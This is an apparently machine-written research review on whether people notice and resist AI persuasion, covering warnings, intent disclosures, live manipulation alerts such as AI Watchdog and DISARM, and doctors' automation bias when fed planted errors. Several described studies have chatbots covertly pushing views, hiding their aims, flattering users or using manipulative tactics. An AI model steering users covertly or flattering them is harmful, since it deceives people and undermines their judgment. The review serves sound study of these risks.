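Warnings about persuasion seem to work largely by prompting people to think of counterarguments, which they may be less inclined to do with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's original view.

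People argued back less when they thought their partner was an AI, and they were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said this was because an AI can't really hold an opinion, or because its position is fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in trying to persuade it. But arguing also reminds people of their own reasons, so arguing less left them less protected against persuasion.

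Detection would not have solved this problem, since the participants could see that their partner disagreed with them, and those in the AI group knew they were talking to a machine. Users who don't argue back may also find hidden steering harder to detect, because objections and follow-up questions can reveal a weak argument or an option the AI has left out.

Believing that a partner is an AI doesn't always make the conversation more persuasive. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that the conversations reduced belief whether or not people recognised the AI as an AI. People who believe in a conspiracy may have more arguments ready than people discussing when to exercise, so they might argue back whoever they think they're talking to. This is a guess, but if it's right, Tomaino's finding applies only to subjects on which people don't have strong views.

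### Estimating how far someone has moved

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models could estimate, from reading a conversation, how much it had changed the user's mind. A user who missed the steering at the time might hope to make the same estimate by rereading the conversation. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations, the assistant had a hidden aim, either harmful (such as making the user dependent on AI) or beneficial. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings moved by nearly 16 points on average, counting moves in either direction.

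Four models then read each transcript, along with the participant's first rating, and predicted the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, but its predictions were off by 14 points on average, compared with nearly 16 for always predicting no change. Some of the correlation may not reflect the conversations, since the models had the first rating and people who give an extreme rating often give a more moderate one the next time.

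Existing tools for detecting manipulative language did worse, with scores that had almost no relationship to how far people's beliefs moved. This is consistent with Akbulut and colleagues' finding about manipulative cues. GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate when the assistant had a harmful aim and used personal information about the participant, with a correlation of 0.54. Shen and colleagues suggest that obvious steering makes belief change easier to predict, but this is tentative because the size of the errors did not differ significantly between conditions for three of the four models.

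Users might do better than these models, because they know what they were thinking and which arguments they had heard before. Under Nisbett and Wilson's test, a user's own report would have to be more accurate than an outsider's prediction, such as the models'. The published comparison checks only the models' predictions against the measured changes, so it doesn't show whether the participants could have done better.

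### What the questions measured

The experiments asked such different questions that their detection rates can't be put on one scale.

| Study | Question | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Did you perceive any bias or steering? | 22.3% said yes | No group free of promotion |
| Salvi and colleagues | Which products did it favour? | 80.1% of those named were sponsored | About 20% by chance |
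| Werner and colleagues | Was it trying to influence your choice? | 61% said yes | No unsteered group |
| Werner and colleagues | Towards which book? | 96.3% of those who said yes were right | 50% by chance |
| Tang and colleagues | Did you notice products or brands? | 67% to 88% did | A group without adverts |
| Sabour and colleagues | No question about motives, only general comments | 8% to 29% mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% to 2.5% with a neutral assistant |

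Answers to a question about "any bias" depend heavily on how suspicious people are and what they count as bias. Asking which product the AI favoured is a better test, because researchers can compare people's accuracy with chance. A question about brands measures attention, and people can answer it correctly without suspecting a sponsor.

None of these questions measures awareness of influence. Tang and colleagues came closer by asking participants whether the chatbot had influenced them. Across all groups, including those without adverts, 21 people said they would follow its suggestions in real life, for instance by using a meal plan. Someone who saw no adverts could truthfully say the chatbot had influenced them, so the answers don't show whether there was any steering or how much the adverts added to the influence of ordinary advice.

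The wording of a question also changes what people look for. Nobody interrupts an everyday chat to ask whether it seems biased, so the unprompted comments in Sabour and colleagues' study are probably the closest to normal use. The paid question about two books better shows what people can notice when they have a reason to think about it.

### Which steering was easiest to notice

People most often noticed steering that resembled advertising or a sales pitch. They identified the favoured book when an assistant kept returning to one of two titles, and they objected to brands that had nothing to do with their task. They were more suspicious of pressure tactics in purchasing decisions than of reassurance about personal problems. Users in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment could flag suspicious messages. They flagged 14% of messages in which the AI implied human feelings or experiences, compared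 with 4% of sycophantic messages and 2% of those that slipped in something the user hadn't asked for.

Placing the sponsored books first was among the hardest forms of steering to notice, but it had little effect on what people chose. Agreeing with users and pursuing a secret aim without added tactics are more worrying, because few people noticed them and they still changed people's judgments substantially. Familiarity with advertising gives users some chance of spotting clumsy sponsored promotion, but it helps much less against an adviser that seems to be on their side.

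## Warnings, disclosures and live alerts against AI persuasion

Most users don't notice on their own when an AI is steering them, so researchers have tried telling them before the conversation, in a banner during it, or message by message. Some of these measures cut persuasion by half or more, but others that seemed just as sensible made no measurable difference.

### Warnings that reduced persuasion

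Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their views on a political topic before and after exchanging at least three rounds of messages with a chatbot instructed to change those views. Before the chat, some read a four-sentence warning that language models sound confident but are not always accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

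In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with 1,992 people, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions with 1,216 people, and a third group also learned which answer the AI had been instructed to push. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%. Knowing which answer the AI was pushing added almost nothing, as the general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale and the specific one by 3.5.

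The 48% figure may overstate the benefit. Across both experiments, the warning reduced movement by an average of about 2.1 points. People without a warning moved by an estimated 8.4 points, so the reduction was only about a quarter by this calculation. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 estimate is very imprecise (0.5 to 16.3), so neither fraction is exact, and the size of the warning's effect is less certain than its existence.

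Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested what a disclosure needs to contain. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, 1,500 UK adults each talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5.6 about one of 60 policies. The researchers chose policies on which AI had strongly shifted opinion in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The chatbot argued for the policy with facts and evidence, and was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

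One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner throughout it. The last group saw the same badge on a longer card, which included the position the chatbot was meant to persuade them to support, quotes from its instructions, and a statement that it had been told to hide its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the disclosure of intent. The experiment was large enough to rule out an AI label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. But people knew they had talked to an AI with or without the label, since 98% to 99% of every group said so, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one.

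People who had read the chatbot's aim and instructions were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, and they reported arguing with it more in their heads. They rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot, but they were not significantly angrier.

Even so, half of the shift remained. Some of it may have been reasonable, because the chatbot relied mainly on evidence. Some may have come from answering the same questions twice, which the study couldn't rule out because every group had a conversation. The people without a disclosure also had a strong hint about the chatbot's motives, because the researchers told everyone it came from a campaign promoting the policy. This hint evidently protected people much less than an explicit statement of the chatbot's aim.

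### Warnings that failed

AI can also influence people by helping them write. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people whether social media is good for society. People whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

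In a follow-up study of 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings reduce the influence of biased AI writing suggestions. Dolan (2026) describes the study in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. Some of them saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long and in favour of the tests, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. On a five-point scale, this group's opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests than those of people who wrote alone. People who read the same arguments as a list before writing shifted less.

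Most users described the assistant as reasonable and balanced, and a majority completely rejected the idea that it had influenced them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

The second experiment tested whether telling people about the assistant's bias, which they might not notice themselves, reduces its influence. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and the researchers measured how far their opinions had moved from those they had reported weeks earlier. Some participants read a warning about the bias before they started, and others learned about it as soon as they had finished. Neither group shifted any less than people who got no warning.

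A debriefing can rebut an AI's specific false claims as well as disclose its bias. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue for a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Afterwards, participants read that the AI had probably given them false information, then talked to a second AI. The second AI had the whole transcript and the first AI's instructions, and its task was to identify and rebut each false claim. By contrast, people who learn only that a writing assistant was biased have to work out for themselves which of their arguments came from it.

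Warnings about sycophancy have also had disappointing results. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the kind of sycophantic AI that Cheng and colleagues had used. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI. For a third group, the banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." For the fourth, it also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

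The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. The other two lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their sense that it was objective and their willingness to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they did not significantly change how much people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. People also felt just as understood and cared for.

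The difference between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The banner about harms reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09. The two estimates are close, though only the first was statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to call a banner ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. By that standard, neither banner about sycophancy could be called ineffective at reducing people's belief that they were in the right. The banner about harms did meet the standard for being ineffective at increasing willingness to make amends.

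Every group talked to the sycophantic AI, so the experiment can't show what share of its influence the banners removed. The banners could still have had a small benefit, but an effect as large as the 0.25 standard deviations from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure seems unlikely.

### Alerts during the conversation

A warning at the start leaves users to work out which messages deserve suspicion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a tool called AI Watchdog that flags those messages for them. A separate AI model checks each message, and an animated dog beside the chat barks when the model detects a manipulative tactic. The alert names the suspected tactic and prompts the user to think about the message, without telling them what to do.

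In their experiment, 150 people (30 per group) planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used a manipulative tactic in 10 of its 28 messages. For instance, it described one hotel warmly in several sentences but gave only one plain sentence to a nearby hotel that was cheaper and had better Google ratings. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative. The researchers also counted how often participants followed the suggestions that came with a tactic.

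| Group | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Live alert that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Live alert that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Across all groups, 80% of people flagged no manipulative messages. The dismissible alert was the only measure that significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got this alert.

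The researchers had expected the alert that required a reply to work best. They suggest that writing the reply may have used up attention people needed to judge the message, but they didn't measure attention. With groups this small, the order of the four measures could easily be due to chance. The two live alerts did not differ significantly, and both briefings came close to a significant effect.

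The alerts were often wrong. In the group with the dismissible alert, the model caught about 87% of the planned manipulative messages but also flagged about 23% of the other messages, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.9. About a third of the alerts were false alarms, even though manipulation was very common in these chats. If only 5% of messages were manipulative, about five in six of the same model's alerts would be false.

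In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden and harmful aim, such as pushing risky decisions on someone who asked about managing money. About half of them used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and a short tutorial. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Users could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them and the hidden aim it served.

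People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, and people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Some of that smaller shift may have happened during the first three replies, before the notice appeared. People's confidence in their beliefs rose by about the same amount in both groups.

However, DISARM displayed the chatbot's own plan instead of detecting tactics from its replies. The chatbot had to choose its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and the interface showed users that choice. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An AI classifier's agreement with them was barely above chance (0.01 to 0.11). The 78% result therefore applies to users who have nearly perfect information about the AI's tactics, which no current tool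 could give them about someone else's chatbot.

| Study | Type of influence | Warning | Effect on influence | Effect on noticing or on views of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | Argument against the user's political view | General or specific, before the chat | Down 48% | No significant change in trust in AI |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Argument for a policy | AI label | None detected | None detected |
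| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Argument for a policy | Aim and instructions | Down from about 13 points to 6.3 | More awareness of persuasion, less warmth |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Biased autocomplete | Bias revealed before or after writing | No reduction | Most users unaware of the bias |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreement with the user in a conflict | Banner about sycophancy | No significant reduction | Lower trust and perceived objectivity |
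| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Ten manipulative messages | Live alert that users could dismiss | Suggestions followed fell from 71.7% to 53.7% | No significant change in flagging |
| Smith and colleagues | Advice with a hidden, harmful aim | Tags and explanations for each reply | Down 78% | Much lower trust in the AI's intentions |

### Why some warnings failed

Whether a warning works seems to depend less on how specific it is than on whether it tells people of a motive they had not considered. Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked as well as their specific one, and the sycophancy banner failed although it described exactly what the chatbot was doing. An AI label gives no motive, and the "Sponsored" labels in the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues marked certain books but did not make the assistant's arguments recognisable as persuasion.

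DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment supports this. Some participants read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Others read that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to balance them, and that people should treat them as tools and not as the final word. The partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the nonpartisan one. Many chatbots already display a similar disclaimer about mistakes, which probably does no more to make users think about motives.

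But disclosing a motive or a known bias is not enough to make a warning work, as the autocomplete experiment shows. The form of the influence may also matter. People can argue with a chatbot that argues with them, and warnings encourage them to do so. An analysis of DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts found that people who had read the strongest partisan warning wrote and argued more, with little sign that they lost interest or dismissed the chatbot. Someone writing an essay with biased suggestions has nobody to argue with and ends up making the case themselves.

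According to Dolan, Williams-Ceci suggests three ways that writing with a biased assistant could change people's opinions. They may adjust their opinion to match what they wrote, infer their opinion from what they wrote, or think of one side's arguments more easily. Knowing that the assistant was biased would not clearly prevent any of these. A list of the same arguments had less effect, which supports this explanation. But opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who never accepted a suggestion. Reading the suggestions may have led those users to write a more one-sided essay, or may have been enough to shift their opinions by itself. A better test would give the same warning to people who argue with a chatbot and people who write with its help, on the same topic.

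Sycophancy gives people even less to argue against, because the AI agrees with them. Forewarning works mainly by making people defend their own views, so it should do little against an AI that never challenges those views. In the Watchdog experiment, people followed 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery, the highest rate for any tactic, compared with 29% when the chatbot favoured one brand. The tactics were used with different kinds of decisions, so this comparison is only suggestive. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that sycophancy works by making people feel understood, and their banners didn't change that feeling.

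Warnings do not always fail when people welcome the AI's conclusion, though. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot tried to make supporters of a policy support it more, and the researchers found no evidence that the disclosure protected supporters less than opponents. A chatbot that agrees with someone about a policy still presents arguments, whereas reassurance about a quarrel may not feel like an attempt to persuade.

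The wording of the sycophancy banner also made it easy to dismiss. Someone who reads that a chatbot "may" agree with them when they are wrong can conclude that they happen to be right this time. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that a general warning doesn't feel personally relevant, especially as people think that others are more easily influenced. This can't be the whole explanation, because Orchinik and Rand's warning was just as general and it worked.

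Williams-Ceci and colleagues wonder whether warnings need to appear next to the biased suggestions. Timing alone doesn't distinguish the warnings that worked from those that failed. The sycophancy banner stayed on screen for the whole conversation, while Orchinik and Rand's participants read their warning once, before they began. The live alerts added an assessment of a particular message, which a permanent banner doesn't provide.

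The explanation that best fits these results is that people resist an AI's influence better when they have an opponent. In both failures, the AI seemed to be helping people say or justify what they already wanted to. DISARM's chatbot seemed helpful too, and people talked to it about subjects on which they had no firm belief to defend. But the interface showed them whose interests each reply served, which gave them someone to argue with. This is only a hypothesis, because the experiments are few and differ in many ways.

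### Noticing and resisting come apart

Warnings can change what people think of an AI more than they change its influence on them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which disclosure changed how people evaluated AI-generated content more readily than what they selected or shared. The sycophancy banners produced a mild version of this pattern. In the DISARM experiment, the disclosures lowered ratings of the chatbot's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations and people's intention to act on its advice by 0.52.

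Rauchfleisch and Jungherr provide the clearest evidence that noticing an AI's influence does not fully protect people. Their participants had read the chatbot's aim, its method and its instructions to hide both the aim and the attempt to steer them, so they didn't have to detect anything. They still moved 6.3 points. The researchers randomly assigned who would know about the steering, unlike in Werner and colleagues' shopping experiment.

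In the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, by contrast, the dismissible alert made people less likely to follow the chatbot, but they flagged about as few messages as people without help. People with the alert later rated how present manipulation had been at an average of 3.1 out of 7, compared with 3.5 in the group without help, a difference that was not significant. People who were better at identifying misinformation flagged slightly more messages but were no better at resisting the chatbot's suggestions.

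Noticing influence and resisting it may be more closely connected than the main result implies. Users who have just seen the dog bark at a message have little reason to flag it too, so a low flagging rate doesn't show that they failed to notice the influence. The researchers also acknowledge that the groups were too small to reveal a modest difference in awareness. Flagging rose from 3.7% to about 10% with the briefings, which was not statistically significant, but the same groups also followed fewer suggestions.

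People can also sense an influence without being able to describe it. One of the 12 people who tried an early version of DISARM reported having "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The tags helped that person describe it. In the main experiment, users seldom raised such suspicions with the chatbot. They argued with the substance of its advice in 28% of their 1,927 messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. About 40% of the messages showed no resistance.

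People who sent more of the unresisting messages moved further towards the harmful belief (r = 0.28). Challenging the chatbot's motives was not reliably related to which way people moved, but it was associated with smaller changes overall. These correlations don't establish which replies protect people, because someone who finds an argument unconvincing is more likely to object to it. They do suggest that people can resist by disputing the advice, without mentioning manipulation.

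### Discernment or blanket distrust

A good warning would make people resist steering while leaving them open to honest information. None of the six main studies tested this properly, because every participant talked to an AI that was steering or flattering them. If the same warning would have made people discount an honest chatbot just as much, it only made them more suspicious.

Orchinik and Rand found that trust in generative AI fell by a non-significant 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, and they take this as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. But general trust doesn't measure whether people can tell the AI's true claims from its false ones. They could trust AI as much as before and still discount everything it tells them about politics, including what is true.

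DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment is more concerning because their chatbot had been instructed to be truthful and was correcting misconceptions. Among people who strongly held a misconception, 34% of those who read no warning completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest warning. That warning also made people slightly less trusting of AI chatbots in general and less willing to use one again to challenge their opinions. A regulator could use such a warning to protect voters, but a politician could just as easily use it to get them to ignore accurate answers.

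In other tasks, warnings have improved people's judgment. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports three experiments in which people classified items with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. In the first two, people who were told its error rate or given a general warning about errors made fewer mistakes and were less likely to pick up the AI's bias. In the third, a general warning reduced the bias when people later worked alone, but they still followed the AI's wrong suggestions while they had its help. These tasks had right answers and involved no persuasion, so the results show only that a warning can do more than make people distrust an AI.

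Live alerts could be more precise than general warnings because they flag particular messages, but their value depends on the detector's accuracy. Participants in the Watchdog experiment made choices after both manipulative and ordinary messages, and comparing the two could show whether the alerts made people more selective or just less cooperative. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report only the choices that followed manipulative messages.

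Smith and colleagues found that trust in AI assistants in general had fallen in both groups by the end of the study, when everyone had learned about the manipulation. Belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell more among people who had used DISARM. Seeing a manipulative chatbot exposed in detail seems to have made them more suspicious of other AI assistants too.

### Did participants say what the researchers expected?

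People who read a warning can guess that the researchers hope they will resist, and may report a smaller change of opinion than they had. This demand effect would make warnings look more effective than they are, particularly when the only measure is a slider that people set before and after the chat.

DISARM is the most exposed to this problem. Just before its users rated their belief again, they saw a final report that gave the share of the chatbot's replies that had used manipulative tactics and described each hidden aim. Someone who had just read it might hesitate to admit agreeing with the chatbot, whatever they privately thought.

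Other results are harder to explain this way. In the first of Orchinik and Rand's experiments, participants also decided which of two organisations with different positions on housing should receive a $100 donation. This decision had real consequences, but it was only one of five items in a combined score. The extra arguing in DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts took effort and happened during the conversation, not in a questionnaire afterwards. The alerts in the Watchdog experiment changed people's choices but not their reports of manipulation, although participants eager to please the researchers would probably have reported more of it.

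Demand effects may have enlarged some of the successes, but they are unlikely to account for all of them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told people outright that the assistant was biased, and the sycophancy banner made the expected answer fairly obvious, yet neither warning reduced the influence. If participants routinely gave the answers they thought researchers wanted, these warnings should have appeared to work too.

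### Repeated use

All of these experiments tested a warning in a single session and measured its effect soon afterwards. They also made the warnings hard to ignore. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept participants on the disclosure page for at least ten seconds, and Smith and colleagues made them complete a tutorial. Someone who uses a chatbot every day would see the same notice hundreds of times. Both Poonsiriwong and colleagues and Smith and colleagues cite research on computer security warnings that found people stop responding to repeated warnings. Changing a warning's appearance slows this decline.

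The first version of DISARM had a permanent panel that listed every tactic and hidden aim so far. The 12 people who tried it rarely used the panel, and some found it overwhelming. The researchers replaced it with a summary that users could open when they wanted. AI Watchdog alerted users about 13 times in a 28-message conversation, which people might tolerate in a paid experiment but probably not every day.

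Repeated alerts might also help if users gradually learned to recognise the flagged tactics, but the alerts would need to be right most of the time. If a tool were wrong five times out of six, users would mostly learn to ignore it or to distrust ordinary advice.

A disclosure of intent depends on the honesty of the company or campaign behind the chatbot, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that these disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit. Campaigns have a reason to avoid them, since participants who read the disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. An independent monitor would not need the operator's cooperation, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that it could also be used to steer people. Such a monitor comments on a conversation while the user reads it, and in their experiment it changed people's choices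 without measurably increasing their awareness of manipulation.

Outside an experiment, warned users can also leave the chat. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required two rounds of conversation, and Smith and colleagues required seven messages, so neither study could measure how many people would have left as soon as they learned the chat's purpose.

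## Trained professionals who take advice from AI

Most people who read the warnings in these experiments had no special knowledge of the subject. Professionals have years of experience in their field, and some have had many hours of training in how AI systems go wrong. Researchers have tested whether this experience and training protect them, mostly by putting mistakes into an AI's advice and measuring how often doctors followed the mistaken advice.

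The trials show whether experts catch mistakes planted in advice, but nobody in them was trying to win the doctors over to a product or an opinion. They leave open whether experts would notice a deliberate campaign, which might use only true statements. A wrong diagnosis should be easier to catch than a slanted one, though, because a doctor can check it against what they know.

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

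*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports the main trial, which took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The researchers designed it to measure automation bias, which is over-reliance on a machine's recommendation, even against contrary evidence. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

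Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could open or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case, and could also use conventional reference sources. Half of the doctors had access to the recommendations as the model wrote them. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. The trial's registration, which MedPath reproduces, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

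Three other doctors, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives average scores of 84.9% for doctors with sound advice and 73.3% for doctors with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 8.3 to 19.7. Doctors with sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

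These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the doctors with flawed advice still put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, either because they rejected the error or because they never opened the recommendation. But in more than a quarter of the cases with planted errors, the flawed advice apparently led them to miss a diagnosis they would otherwise have put first.

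Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that every participant in the trial had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained doctors might have done a good deal worse, so the trial doesn't show that the training was useless.

### Is this a special bias?

The doctors may have scored lower because the information was wrong, not because they have a special bias towards machines. A misprint in a textbook or a colleague's mistake might also have misled them.

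The trial can't rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a person or a book. Every group also received advice, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong recommendations with the loss of any help that correct ones would have given.

An experiment that Sánchez describes also supports this explanation. Doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

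Other studies did compare AI-assisted work with unaided work, and they show that bad AI advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy below its level without AI. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). For one task, consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed a crucial point in the interviews. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% got the answer right, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4. The researchers did not plant the error, but they chose a task they knew was beyond the model.

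It can be sensible to follow an adviser who is sometimes wrong. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 75% of cases and an AI is right in 90%, and their errors are unrelated. The AI is right and the doctor wrong in 22.5% of cases (0.90 × 0.25), while the doctor is right and the AI wrong in only 7.5% (0.10 × 0.75), so the doctor should usually follow the AI when they disagree.

If half of the AI's recommendations contain errors, as they did for one group in the trial, the two figures become 12.5% and 37.5%, so the doctor should usually stick with their own judgment. A doctor reading a single fluent recommendation cannot easily tell which situation they are in. If they trust the AI as much as its usual performance warrants, they will do badly in a trial like this one.

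The trial therefore doesn't establish a bias specific to AI advice, and the experiment with human and AI advice suggests that there may not be one. Even so, wrong information lowered the doctors' scores, although they had been taught to look for these errors and should have had the medical knowledge to identify them. If doctors follow an AI much as they would follow a colleague, teaching them about AI may help less than giving them a second opinion.

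### Adding a second opinion

The same researchers then tested a kind of automated second opinion in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). This time 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and everyone's advice contained planted errors in three of them.

One group saw only the recommendations. The other group first saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. Beside each recommendation, they also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured light, based on the average rating from three language models from different families. Lahore University of Management Sciences, the trial's sponsor, registered the rule for the colours. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and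 green, which still came with a caution, only at 100%.

Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. That is about half of the 14-point loss in the first trial, but the comparison is loose because the two trials used different doctors and versions of ChatGPT. The trial also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the general accuracy figure and how much from the lights.

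The lights probably helped by showing doctors which recommendations to check, as the barking dog did for chatbot users in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment. If so, the other models did much of the detecting. Their task was also relatively easy, because an error that a researcher inserts by hand is unlikely to appear in three other models' answers, so they should disagree with it. Models that learned from similar texts may share an error that arises naturally, which could then receive a green light.

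An average over all six cases also doesn't show whether the doctors became more selective or just more cautious about every recommendation. That would require comparing the cases with bad recommendations to those with good ones. If the lights worked as intended, doctors should have rejected more of the bad recommendations while still accepting the good ones.

### What AI-literacy training teaches

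Evidence on training from outside these two trials is mixed. In the BCG experiment, a third group of consultants received GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. Only 60% of them solved the difficult case, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 without the overview. Teaching people to write prompts may encourage them to rely on a model more, which is harmful when the model is wrong.

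Requarth describes a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from the American law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about how well they had done, but judged it less accurately. The researchers did not assign people to learn about AI, so the knowledge may not have caused the overconfidence. The result still suggests that an expert's feeling of control over the tool is weak evidence of actual control.

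*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from a language model's help when they also receive AI-literacy training. This is compatible with the results from Pakistan, because a doctor who uses an AI more skilfully will gain more from its good answers but could still be misled by its bad ones.

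Doctors also fail to use good advice from AI, so teaching them to distrust it wouldn't solve the problem. Sánchez reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 American doctors worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little, but one explanation the researchers offered is that the doctors dismissed correct suggestions. Doctors need to get better at telling good advice from bad, and a course that only lowers their trust would lead them to ignore more of GPT-4's good answers.

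The training that made intelligence analysts better at telling real images from generated ones used examples of both. A course for doctors could similarly mix sound and flawed recommendations and give the right answer after each one. This would be harder with slanted advice, because experts may disagree about whether a given emphasis is fair.

### Experience with the task

Long experience seems to help professionals resist wrong advice from AI, but not enough. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

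| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

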